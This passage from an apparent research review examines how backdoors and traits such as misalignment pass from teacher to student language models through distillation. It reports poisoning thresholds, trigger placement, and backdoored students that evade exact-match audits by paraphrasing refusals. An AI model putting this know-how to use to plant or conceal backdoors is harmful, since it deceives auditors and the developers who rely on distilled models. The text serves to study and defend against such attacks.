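The Qwen teachers' text may even have contained more than a hundred refusals. The teachers refused 4% to 5.5% of plain test prompts, against 0.5% for the original model, and at that rate 3,000 answers to Dolly questions would include that many, although Mansurov and colleagues do not report a count. If so, the students trained on text were trained on refusals that followed questions with no trigger, and those examples did not link refusing to the trigger.

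*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found a similar advantage for logits with a harmless trait, a teacher's preference for a particular animal. Students picked up the preference more consistently, and after less training, from the teacher's probabilities than from text. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did, which makes sense if each text carries thousands of probabilities. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because students in the text condition trained on numbers, while those in the logit condition trained on prose they had written themselves.

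### A working backdoor that scores zero

Exact matching, the usual measure in backdoor research, scored every distilled student at 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time according to the judge. Ignoring capitals and punctuation did not change the scores.

Some of the students' reworded refusals were standard apologies. Others said that the question was not understood, which was especially common with the composite trigger, whose scattered words leave the prompt ungrammatical. Others treated a harmless request, such as one for a sales forecast, as if it were forbidden.

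Logit distillation probably produces these paraphrases because the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities only along the answers the teacher wrote. The student can learn that the teacher gives an unusually high probability to starting an apology. But it is rarely or never trained on how the teacher would continue one, so it continues with refusals it had already learned.

Even an auditor who knew both the trigger and the target sentence, far more than auditors usually know, could therefore test one of these students, find no match in any reply and pass the student as clean. Reading the replies might not help much either, because a refusal that blames a malformed prompt looks like sensible input checking. To see that the trigger caused the refusal, the auditor would have to compare it with the reply to the same prompt without the trigger.

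Searching for typical refusal phrases instead of the full sentence also causes errors. *sudoLLM* (2025) describes models that were told to refuse with a set sentence but produced many variants of it. A filter for words such as "sorry" also caught replies that expressed sympathy and then gave medical advice.

A model used as judge avoids both problems but also needs checking. Mansurov and colleagues found that their judge agreed with exact matching to within one percentage point on the teachers, and with human labels on 49 of 50 sampled replies. The teachers' replies are easy to judge because they contain the target sentence, and fifty examples are too few to show much about how the judge handles rare kinds of paraphrase. Another classifier, LlamaGuard-3, did worse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that it usually counted fewer refusals of harmless questions than a list of phrases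 did, at least in fine-tuned models. LlamaGuard-3 was built to flag unsafe content, not refusals, so an auditor can't assume that any model will work as a judge.

### Six questions on a benchmark

The second property is harder to judge. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and then distilled students on the same kinds of number sequences and Dolly questions. They tested the students on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that the teachers had trained on. No student saw a benchmark question during distillation, yet 15 of the 16 combinations of student and channel scored higher than the original model. Students distilled through text gained an average of 3.2 points when trained on number sequences and 4.8 points when trained on Dolly.

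On 198 questions, a gain of 3 points is six questions. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 3.2 points for an accuracy of 28%. (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same formula to a coding test of 164 problems and gets 4 points.) The difference between two models is noisier still, at about 4.5 points, if their errors are unrelated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, which removes the noise they share. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall back to 3.2 points, so a typical gain here is about one standard error and the largest, 6.6 points, about two.

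The many upward results are some evidence, but less than they seem, because the four channels for each student share one baseline score. If that score is low by chance, all four gains look larger. Three of the four original models scored within about one percentage point of the 25% expected from guessing.

For the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers also ran a control with a clean teacher, which had no benchmark training. They repeated the comparison on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Before distillation, this student scored 26.3% on GPQA Diamond and 50.0% on ARC-Challenge.

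| Training data | GPQA, clean teacher | GPQA, benchmark teacher | ARC, clean teacher | ARC, benchmark teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, text | 28.3 | 29.8 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| Numbers, logits | 28.3 | 29.3 | 52.0 | 55.5 |
| Dolly, text | 26.3 | 31.3 | 49.2 | 57.3 |
| Dolly, logits | 25.8 | 29.8 | 49.0 | 56.7 |

The paper's most striking claim is that knowledge of GPQA passes through lists of numbers. In that setting, the benchmark teacher's students beat the clean teacher's by three questions with text and two with logits. With Dolly, they lead by ten and eight, which is suggestive. The ARC results are firmer because that test has about 1,170 questions, so the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly two points. The benchmark teacher's students lead there by 3.5 to 8.9 points. The clean teacher's students range from 47.4% to 52.0%, which roughly indicates how much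 scores vary for other reasons.

The ARC gains do not show contamination, as Mansurov and colleagues point out, because the teacher trained on different questions from those in the test. The gains may not show a transfer of science knowledge either. The clean teacher scored 73.7% on ARC, almost 24 points above the student, but its students gained little or nothing. Fine-tuning raised the teacher's score by another 7 points, and its students then gained 5 to 7. The students therefore acquired some effect of the fine-tuning, which had taught the teacher to answer a fixed template with a single letter. The evaluation used the same template and compared the probabilities of the letters, so a student that had learned only this format would improve too. A teacher trained in the same format on unrelated questions would have been a better control than a clean one.

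Gemma students showed no clear ARC gain, with changes between −0.9 and +0.8 points. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the models were already too good to improve. A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuned Gemma teacher had no improvement to pass on, since it scored 88.6%, slightly below the original model's 89.4%.

*Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) provides better evidence that logits can carry benchmark answers. It trained a small BERT model on GPQA Diamond itself, then distilled it on medical exam questions. A two-layer student averaged 73.9% on GPQA Diamond over three runs, against 25.8% for one trained on the same medical questions without the teacher's logits. Even when every answer option in the medical questions was replaced with the same meaningless string, a student scored 50%. The distillation questions were multiple-choice, like the benchmark's, which probably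 helps explain why the effect was so much larger.

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small teacher network on random points with random labels from three classes, so there was no pattern to learn. The teacher memorised them all. Students trained on 60% of the points and were tested on the rest, where they could beat chance only by using information from the teacher. Those given the bare labels got about 30% right, no better than guessing, while those given the teacher's probabilities got about 50%. In a larger experiment with a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, some students recovered every held-out example. The result depended on a high softmax temperature, which makes small probabilities easier to learn from. At a very low temperature, the probabilities reduce to bare labels and the advantage disappears.

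### Two properties measured on different scales

The contrast between benchmark knowledge, which students pick up from text, and the backdoor, which they don't, is partly due to how each is measured. Benchmark training raised the Qwen teacher's GPQA Diamond score by 32 points, and training on text raised its same-size students' scores by 3 points, about a tenth as much. The backdoored teachers' refusal rate when the trigger was present rose by nearly 100 points, while no student trained on text rose more than 3 points above its original model. Benchmark knowledge still transferred better, but both fractions are small, and the benchmark fraction is less certain.

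The two tests also differ in sensitivity. In the refusal test, the model always wrote its most likely token, so a student whose chance of starting a refusal had risen from 0.1% to 20% would still have scored zero if another opening was more likely. The benchmark score depends on which of four letters has the highest probability. If a model is close to guessing, those probabilities may be nearly tied, so a small shift can change its answer.

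Mansurov and colleagues also measured the refusal sentence's probability directly, and it rose even in the students trained on text. On triggered prompts, the original Gemma-4B model gave each token of the sentence a typical probability of 0.04. This rose to 0.25 after training on text from Dolly and to 0.56 after training on logits. The measurement has no clean-teacher control and covers only prompts with a trigger, so the rise may be a general effect of training on Dolly answers. The experiment shows that the students trained on text did not refuse, but it doesn't prove that text transmits nothing of the backdoor.

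### Why rare triggers partly worked this time

De Muri and colleagues found that rare triggers do not survive distillation, but Mansurov and colleagues found that rare triggers such as the invented word and the two numbers partly do. Both studies used the same invented word. In De Muri and colleagues' test, it triggered the backdoor on 23.3% of harmful requests in the teacher and 0.7% in the student. In Mansurov and colleagues' test, students trained on logits from Dolly refused between 11% and 41.5% of prompts that contained it. Mansurov and colleagues do not discuss the conflict, probably because they mistake the earlier test for sequence distillation, which would make the two results agree.

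Most of De Muri and colleagues' teachers had weak backdoors, with success rates of 10% to 37%, so their students had less to inherit. But weak backdoors can't be the whole explanation, because one teacher responded to its trigger 93.3% of the time and its student only 2.0%. A shortage of student training doesn't explain the difference either, since De Muri and colleagues distilled on 52,000 instructions and Mansurov and colleagues on only 3,000.

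The target behaviour is a more likely cause. De Muri and colleagues' backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, so the student had to overcome its own safety training, and only full compliance counted. The students here already knew how to refuse, and any clear refusal counted. A teacher's greater readiness to refuse can also show in its probabilities on any ordinary question, whereas greater readiness to help with crimes shows mainly on requests for such help, which are rare in common instruction datasets. This fits the results for the teacher with the strong backdoor, which gave harmful answers to 12.7% of harmful requests even without its trigger, while its student did so on only 1.3%. However, De Muri and colleagues' composite trigger did pass a jailbreaking backdoor to a student through the same dataset.

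The way Mansurov and colleagues trained the teacher may have contributed. They used about a thousand examples, half of them poisoned, which seems to have made the teachers more likely to refuse any prompt, since the Qwen teachers refused plain questions. The student could then have copied this general tendency, so that an odd word or number in the prompt was enough to make it refuse. That would explain how a trigger absent from the distillation data could work. Two tests would check this account. One would give the same teachers a jailbreaking target while keeping everything else fixed, and the other would try the finished students on odd words that no teacher had trained on.

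## When some training prompts contain the trigger

A student that never sees a rare trigger has little chance of learning how its teacher responds to it. But a developer who gathers prompts from users or the web can't be sure that none contain the trigger, and the attacker who published the teacher may manage to plant a few that do. The student then trains directly on the teacher's responses to the trigger. Experiments from 2026 measured how few such prompts are enough to backdoor the student, and whether the student copies the teacher's backdoor or learns a different one from the poisoned prompts.

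### A backdoor that changes on the way

Sumit and colleagues distilled teachers from three model families into smaller students: Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters to 0.5 billion), Llama 3.2 (3 billion to 1 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion to 1 billion). Each student trained on 3,000 ordinary instructions, 150 of which contained a rare two-character string that made the teacher refuse. The students learned from the teacher's written responses and its next-token probabilities along those responses. For half of the teachers, the string appeared at a random position between words in both the teacher's and the student's training, and for the other half it always appeared at the end of the instruction. The researchers trained three teachers for each combination of model family and string position.

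They then tested every model on 120 new instructions, each with the trigger, with each of six other two-character strings, and with nothing added. If $A$ is the refusal rate with the exact trigger and $C_j$ the rate with control string $j$, selectivity is

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

The Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of instructions with the trigger and 51% of those with a control string, so their selectivity was 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, so their selectivity was 0.16 − 0.19 = −0.03. The table shows the refusal rates, as percentages averaged over three teachers, and the selectivity.

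| Family and trigger position | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, controls | Student, trigger | Student, controls | Teacher's selectivity | Student's selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 0.450 | −0.026 |
| Llama, random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 28.4 | 0.612 | 0.190 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 25.5 | 0.858 | 0.537 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 43.7 | 0.005 | 0.513 |
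| Llama, end | 100.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 5.8 | 0.294 | 0.910 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7 | 13.1 | 97.4 | 16.9 | 0.866 | 0.805 |

All nine students were less selective than their teachers when the trigger was placed randomly. When the trigger was at the end, all six Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers, and the Gemma students differed little from theirs. Attack success rates alone would not show this, since Qwen's teachers and students both refused at least 95% of instructions with the trigger at the end.

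Selectivity can fall because the backdoor fails to transfer or because it becomes broader. The randomly placed backdoor did not transfer in Qwen. The students refused 12% of instructions with nothing added, so they had learned to refuse more often but not when to refuse. The Gemma students still refused 79% of triggered instructions, but their refusals after control strings rose from 14% to 26%, so their backdoor had become broader. It had also become weaker, which accounts for about two-thirds of their lost selectivity. Broadening is clearer in an extra experiment where the trigger was an eight-word sentence at the end of the instruction. The Qwen students refused after that sentence almost as often as their teachers (96% against nearly 100%), but their refusals after other sentences rose from 45% to 56%.

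Sumit and colleagues count only refusals that use the exact wording, so the Qwen students that seem not to have inherited the backdoor may have refused in different words, as Mansurov and colleagues' students did. This is less likely for the Qwen students because the refusal sentence appears 150 times in the training text.

### What the poisoned prompts teach by themselves

A student trained on triggered prompts might learn the backdoor from those examples alone, regardless of the teacher's weights. To test this, Sumit and colleagues trained students on the same 3,000 prompts without a teacher. They paired the 150 triggered prompts with the fixed refusal and the other 2,850 with responses written by people. In the two settings where the teacher's effect seemed interesting, they also trained students on the teacher's text without its probabilities. The table gives the selectivity of each kind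 of student.

| Family and trigger position | No teacher | Teacher's text only | Text and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, end | 0.013 | 0.398 | 0.513 |
| Llama, end | 0.886 | not tested | 0.910 |
| Gemma, end | 0.771 | not tested | 0.805 |
| Qwen, random | −0.012 | not tested | −0.026 |
| Llama, random | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.190 |
| Gemma, random | 0.098 | not tested | 0.537 |

When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students learned nearly the whole backdoor from 150 examples. This is ordinary poisoning, and replacing the backdoored teacher with human-written answers would not have prevented it if the attacker could also write the responses. The three Llama teachers' selectivity ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, but all three students ended at about 0.91 because each learned from the data which strings should activate the backdoor.

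The teacher mattered for Qwen's very small student, and for Llama and Gemma when the trigger was placed randomly. Sumit and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have established it, that a trigger in a fixed position gives the student 150 consistent examples, while a randomly placed one appears in 150 different contexts and is harder to learn without help. The three students also differ in size and in how much smaller they are than their teachers, so the Qwen student's dependence on its teacher may have nothing to do with the model family.

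The teacher's text alone recovered about three-quarters of what the Qwen student gained from full distillation, and about half in Llama. Mansurov and colleagues found that text carried almost none of a backdoor, but their text contained no triggered prompts, while this text pairs the trigger with the refusal 150 times. Surprisingly, the text-only students also learned the backdoor better than students with no teacher, even though both groups saw the same refusals after the same triggered prompts. The teacher's 2,850 ordinary responses must therefore have helped, perhaps because they were easier to fit. The average training loss on them was between 0.6 and 1.0, against 1.9 to 2.1 on the human-written ones, and Sumit and colleagues think this left the student more capacity for the few poisoned examples. If they are right, the Qwen teacher's text mostly made the poison easier to learn. Rewriting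 the human responses in the teacher's style would test this, but they leave that for later work.

The training data also determined where in a prompt the trigger worked. The Gemma teachers were trained with the trigger at the end of instructions, but when the researchers moved it inside the instruction, the teachers still refused 44%, 84% and 89% of the time. Their distilled students refused only 10% to 14% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% when the trigger was at the end. Students trained without a teacher showed the same restriction. An evaluator who tested the students only with the trigger in mid-sentence, knowing that the teacher responded to it anywhere, would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor.

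### How probabilities teach a refusal that nobody writes

In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, the refusal is visible in the training text. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* that a backdoor can also pass to the student through on-policy distillation, even though the student writes the responses itself and, having no backdoor at first, answers triggered prompts normally. They used models that describe pictures, with teachers that refuse whenever a faint textured patch appears in the corner of the image.

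Suppose the student receives a picture with the patch and writes an ordinary caption that begins "A dog". For the same picture, the teacher gives most of its first-word probability to words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry". Training compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so the difference on "Sorry" affects the student's update even though neither model wrote that word. The student's probability of opening with a refusal rises a little. Its next caption probably still begins "A dog", and training raises the refusal probability again.

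The size of each push follows from the reverse KL loss. Let $P$ be the student's total probability for all words that open a refusal, $Q$ the teacher's, and $z = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ the student's log-odds of refusing. If the two models agree about the relative probabilities of words within the refusal group and within the rest, the loss pushes $z$ upwards by

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = P(1-P)\left(\ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} - \ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right)$$

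The bracket is the gap between the teacher's log-odds and the student's. This gap is largest at the start, but the factor $P$ in front is tiny at that point. For example, if $Q$ is 0.9 and $P$ is 0.001, the push is only 0.009. Once $P$ has risen to 0.1, the push is 0.40, more than forty times as strong. Under forward KL, the usual loss in logit distillation, the push would be $Q - P$, or 0.899 at the start, so a backdoor can begin to form much sooner.

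This predicts a long quiet period and then a sudden rise. Fu and colleagues estimate that the training needed before the rise begins is roughly inversely proportional to the student's initial probability of refusing. The later stage is also faster because, once the student starts to write refusals itself, the teacher scores those too and gives higher scores to continuing them. Fu and colleagues' measurements fit this account, since the probability of refusal words rose on triggered pictures while the students were still describing all of them.

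The derivation assumes that training compares all tokens. In the single-token version, training directly raises the probability of "Sorry" only when the student writes it. Otherwise, "Sorry" gains only a tiny share of the probability that training takes away from "A".

### Filtering out the student's refusals

Students still learned the backdoor after Fu and colleagues removed all of the students' own refusals from the training data. They tested six teacher-student pairs from the LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL families, with the patch in 10% of the training pictures, or 15% for one pair. After 400 steps, the students refused 78.07% to 99.67% of pictures with the patch and 0.07% to 1.50% of pictures without it. The same filter greatly reduced the attack success rate when the students trained on responses written by the teacher, whether or not they also received the teacher's probabilities.

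The filter may have been less thorough than this suggests. Over 800 steps it kept 86% to 94% of the responses to triggered pictures. If the students refused most of these pictures from step 400 on, nearly half of the responses should have been refusals. Either many refusals passed the filter, or the students refused much less often during training than in the tests.

A second experiment doesn't depend on a filter. For one Qwen pair, Fu and colleagues had the student write captions before training and used those same captions throughout. An untrained student doesn't refuse to describe a picture because it contains a faint patch, so the captions contained essentially no refusals. After 400 steps, this student refused 0.4% of triggered pictures, compared with 74% for a student that wrote new captions at every step. After 800 steps, both refused more than 98%. The teacher's probabilities are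 therefore enough to transfer the backdoor, and having the student write new captions mainly makes it appear sooner.

### Trigger words in text prompts

The same group, Fu, Zheng and colleagues, ran similar experiments on text in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026). They trained teachers to comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a particular uncommon word, worked naturally into a background sentence. They then distilled Llama and Qwen students on about 10,000 prompts, in a single pass of 150 steps. When 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the students' attack success rates ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%. At 2%, the highest rate was 89.2%. Removing harmful responses from the student's text again changed the pattern little.

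The method also worked for other behaviours at 2% exposure. Students flipped the label of a film review in more than 90% of triggered cases and answered in the style of a pirate in 69% to 77%.

To locate the signal, Fu and colleagues paired each triggered prompt with a copy in which a synonym replaced the trigger word. They averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the two prompts and trained the student on that average for both. This removed only the difference due to the trigger. The gap between the attack success rate and the false trigger rate fell almost to zero. In another test, they reversed the direction of the difference in half of the pairs. The gap shrank again, and in some settings it became negative. Since only the teacher's probabilities changed, these tests are good evidence that the difference between the paired distributions carries the backdoor.

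The evidence that on-policy distillation spreads backdoors better than other methods is less firm. With a Llama teacher and student of the same size and 2% exposure, the results in percentages were:

| Training method | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2 | 15.8 | 73.3 |
| Logit distillation on the teacher's text | 61.7 | 8.3 | 53.3 |
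| Sequence distillation | 56.7 | 6.7 | 50.0 |
| Reverse KL on the teacher's text | 53.3 | 16.7 | 36.7 |

The figures are averages over three runs, and all of them are consistent with a test of only 40 prompts per run. If the test was that small, one prompt changes a run's rate by 2.5 points, and a rate near 60% has a standard error of almost 8 points in a single run. On-policy distillation probably produced the strongest backdoor here, but it is uncertain how much stronger it was than the others.

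In the picture experiments, by contrast, students trained on the teacher's responses developed the backdoor earlier than those trained with on-policy distillation when few training prompts contained the trigger. The results may differ because of how likely the student is to produce the backdoored behavior before training. A chat model already complies with some harmful requests, but a captioning model almost never declines to describe a photograph. With on-policy distillation, the backdoor would therefore develop after a long delay for pictures and almost immediately for harmful requests. Neither paper tests this explanation.

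### How many triggered prompts it takes

In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) also found that backdoors can pass through on-policy distillation. They studied the case where a developer uses a cautious teacher to make a student safer. Their Qwen teachers complied with about 90% of harmful requests that ended with a fixed string, and with fewer than 5% of other harmful requests. The students trained on 1,000 harmful requests without the string and between 10 and 100 with it. The loss compared teacher and student on the student's 16 most probable tokens.

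Before distillation, the students complied with 16% to 33% of harmful requests, with or without the trigger. Afterwards, they complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. A developer running an ordinary safety test would therefore see a clear improvement even in students that had acquired the backdoor.

Exposure percentages are hard to compare across these studies because the datasets differ in size and some students saw the same prompts many times. The table gives counts instead. For the picture models, each count is the approximate number of pictures processed by step 400.

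| Experiment | Triggered prompts | Passes through the data | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumit and colleagues, Qwen, trigger at the end | 60 of 3,000 | 2 | 7.0 |
| Same models | 150 of 3,000 | 2 | 95.0 |
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen 3B to 3B | 10 of 1,010 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Same models | 10 of 1,010 | 16 | about 67 |
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen 3B to 1.5B | 30 of 1,030 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Same models | 30 of 1,030 | 16 | 80.9 |
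| Fu and colleagues, text, four pairs | about 50 of 10,000 | 1 | 31.7 to 71.7 |
| Fu and colleagues, pictures, Qwen 7B to 3B | 480 of 6,400 | about 1 | 0.0 |
| Same models | 640 of 6,400 | about 1 | 72.8 |

When very few training prompts contain the trigger, the backdoor usually seems absent. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, eight passes over data with ten triggered prompts left the 3B student safer than before, even with the trigger present. Its compliance fell from 32.5% to 2.4% because it had learned to refuse and also refused triggered requests. Another eight passes over the same data reversed this and produced a strong backdoor, so a low rate may mean only that training stopped early. In the two pairs with a larger teacher and a smaller student that they followed for sixteen passes, the rate stayed near zero with ten triggered prompts, though longer training might have changed that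 too.

The rate seems to depend on how many times the trigger appears in the student's training in total. Among Luo and colleagues' 1.5B students, 30 prompts used twelve times each gave 18.8%, 50 used eight times gave 20.1%, and 100 used eight times gave 98.4%. The pattern is only rough, because 70 prompts used eight times gave 39.7%, less than the 80.9% from 30 prompts used sixteen times, despite more total exposures.

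The picture models crossed their thresholds so abruptly that an average can mislead. With the patch in 7.5% of pictures, one Qwen pair had an average attack success rate of 66.5% and a standard deviation of 57.6 points over three runs. Those figures are consistent with two runs near 100% and one at zero. The threshold also varied widely between model families. With the patch in 5% of pictures, an InternVL student reached 97.5% after 100 steps, by which point it had processed about 80 triggered pictures.

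The choice of tokens to compare also affected timing, and the single-token version was slower, as expected. After twelve passes with ten triggered prompts, Luo and colleagues' 3B student complied with 44.7% of triggered requests when the loss covered 16 tokens, but only 1.9% when it covered just the token the student wrote. Limiting the size of each update slowed the backdoor further in some settings but made little difference by the end in others. With 50 triggered prompts, the 3B student complied with about 70% of triggered requests after twelve passes, whether or not updates were limited. By contrast, Fu and colleagues' student refused too much. When the loss covered the ten tokens the teacher rated highest and 2.5% of pictures had the patch, it refused every picture, with or without the patch.

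Neither text study of on-policy distillation reports refusal or compliance rates for a set of unrelated control strings. This matters most for Luo and colleagues, who put a fixed string at the end of prompts to Qwen2.5 models, because Sumit and colleagues' Qwen teachers responded to almost any string in that position, though they learned their backdoor by a different training method. The reported success rates may also overstate the harm. In two example replies from Luo and colleagues, the student treats the trigger as an acronym, invents a meaning for it and builds absurd criminal advice around it. A classifier for unsafe text can count such a reply as a success even though it would help nobody.

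All the results in the table depend on an attacker who supplies the teacher and also gets the trigger into the student's prompts. Song and Zheng say this about Luo and colleagues' attack, and add that the attack isn't evidence that backdoors form by themselves under clean supervision. When Sumit and colleagues removed all triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. With no patches in the training pictures, all six of Fu and colleagues' pairs had an attack success rate of zero. Without triggered prompts, a backdoor transfers only if something in ordinary data already affects the teacher, as common words do in De Muri and colleagues' work.

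Fu and colleagues report one apparent exception. They replaced the patch with a faint random texture over the whole picture and trained a teacher to keep writing normal captions while giving refusal words a probability of up to 0.2. A student distilled only on unaltered photographs then refused 73.0% of textured pictures and 5.0% of plain ones. They suggest that natural photographs contain enough fine texture to raise the teacher's refusal probability slightly, which would make this another trigger that clean data partly contains. They did not measure that rise, and they call the mechanism unclear. It is also hard to see why a student imitating a teacher with a refusal probability of about 0.2 would refuse nearly three-quarters of the time.

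## Traits passed on through unrelated data

A backdoor that stays hidden in ordinary use gives a student model little to learn from ordinary data. A trait that the teacher has all the time may be easier to pass on, even through data that seems unrelated to it. This kind of transfer is called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained models only on lists of numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for owls, and the models picked up the same preference.

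### Owls, numbers and a misaligned teacher

Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) telling it that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every continuation that did not fit a strict number format. To create the student, they fine-tuned the same original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

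The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 teachers named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone can't account for the difference.

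Fine-tuning on insecure code made another teacher misaligned, meaning that it tended to give harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but students trained on them still became misaligned. So did students trained on the teacher's step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems, even though the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned.

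The filters might have missed some disguised reference to owls. Cloud and colleagues searched for one using language models as classifiers and by reading many examples themselves, and found nothing. A test with different base models gives stronger evidence against this explanation. If the numbers referred to owls in some code, any capable model might learn it, but numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no reliable effect on a Qwen2.5 student. Preferences passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier checkpoint.

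Cloud and colleagues found the effect with program code as well as numbers, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports animal preferences passing through eight further kinds of training task. The effect is less reliable in models with public weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, note that Cloud and colleagues' Qwen students picked up preferences for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. The strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models.

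### Why a shared starting point helps

A short calculation shows why the training data need not resemble the trait. Let $\theta_0$ be the student's weights and $\theta_0 + d$ the teacher's, so that $d$ is everything the teacher's special training changed. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of a model's outputs on the training inputs, and let $J$ be the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If $d$ is small,

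$$f(\theta_0 + d) \approx f(\theta_0) + Jd$$

The student minimises the squared error $L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0 + d)\rVert^2$. At $\theta_0$ the gradient of this loss is about $-J^\top J d$, so one training step of size $\eta$ moves the student by $\Delta = \eta J^\top J d$. The inner product of this move with $d$ is

$$d^\top \Delta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

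The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards it unless $Jd = 0$, that is, unless the teacher's changes have no first-order effect on the outputs the student trains on. The inputs can be number lists, program code or random noise.

In a simple case, moving towards the teacher also moves the student towards the trait. If the teacher acquired the trait through one small gradient-descent step on a trait loss $T$, then $d = -\varepsilon \nabla T(\theta_0)$. The student's step changes that loss by about $\nabla T^\top \Delta = -\tfrac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\lVert Jd\rVert^2$, which is zero or negative. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a single, sufficiently small step.

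If a student starts from different weights and has its own Jacobian $J_S$, the teacher's change contributes $\eta J_S^\top J d$ to the student's step. The inner product of this contribution with $d$ is $\eta (J_S d)^\top (Jd)$, which can be negative because the same change of weights may affect the two models' outputs in opposite ways. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes a similar argument without the algebra. It argues that when a teacher writes numbers, its network turns a bias into a shift in those numbers almost at random, and only a student with the same random structure can recover the bias from the shift.

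Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the network has extra outputs that no one trains directly. They still change during the teacher's training because they share internal layers with the digit outputs. The student learns only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. It can then classify digits without having seen any digits, labels or digit scores from the teacher. Hinton and colleagues' student also learned to recognise 3s without seeing any in training, but it had trained on other digits.

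### What one step leaves open

A positive inner product can be very small. Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher differs from the student only in the second, so $d = (0, 1)$. If the output on a number prompt depends strongly on the first weight and weakly on the second, with $J = (1, 0.1)$, the student's first step points along $(0.1, 0.01)$. It moves ten times as far along the first weight, which has nothing to do with the trait, as along the second. Training on this prompt ends near $(0.099, 0.0099)$, where the student matches the teacher's output exactly but has copied only about 1% of the teacher's change to the second weight. Adding a second prompt with $J = (1, 0.2)$ would determine both weights, but the student would need many steps to reach the teacher's values.

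The calculation also assumes that $J$ stays constant, but in long training both the student's weights and its Jacobian change. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local statement near the shared starting point. A teacher that moves further from that point sends a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps will move the student towards the trait.

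A student that trains on text also sees one sampled token at each position instead of the teacher's probabilities. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, work out the consequence. For a model with softmax outputs, the Fisher matrix $F$ replaces $J^\top J$; it measures how strongly each direction of change affects the model's probabilities. Let $\lambda_i$ be the strength of direction $i$ and $\delta_i$ the teacher's displacement along it. After $k$ steps the student has recovered a fraction $\phi_i = 1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^k$ of that displacement. With $N$ sampled tokens, the expected squared error is roughly

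$$(1 - \phi_i)^2 \delta_i^2 + \frac{\phi_i^2}{N\lambda_i}$$

Training reduces the first term, which is what the student has yet to learn, and increases the second, which is sampling noise the student has fitted. Both are worst in directions that barely affect the numbers, where $\lambda_i$ is small.

Chen and colleagues tested this with teachers made by adding a single vector to a model's internal activations. The student could learn only a vector of the same kind, so they could measure how closely the two vectors matched. A Qwen2.5-7B student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences when it was given the teacher's full probabilities. When it was given only the sampled numbers from 500 sequences, its error was lowest after 100 updates and then rose. With each doubling of the data, the lowest error came later, at 190, 330, 560 and 880 updates. More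 samples from the same 500 prompts helped as much as new prompts did, so the student mainly needed more data to average out the noise. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for students trained by updating their weights, as most are.

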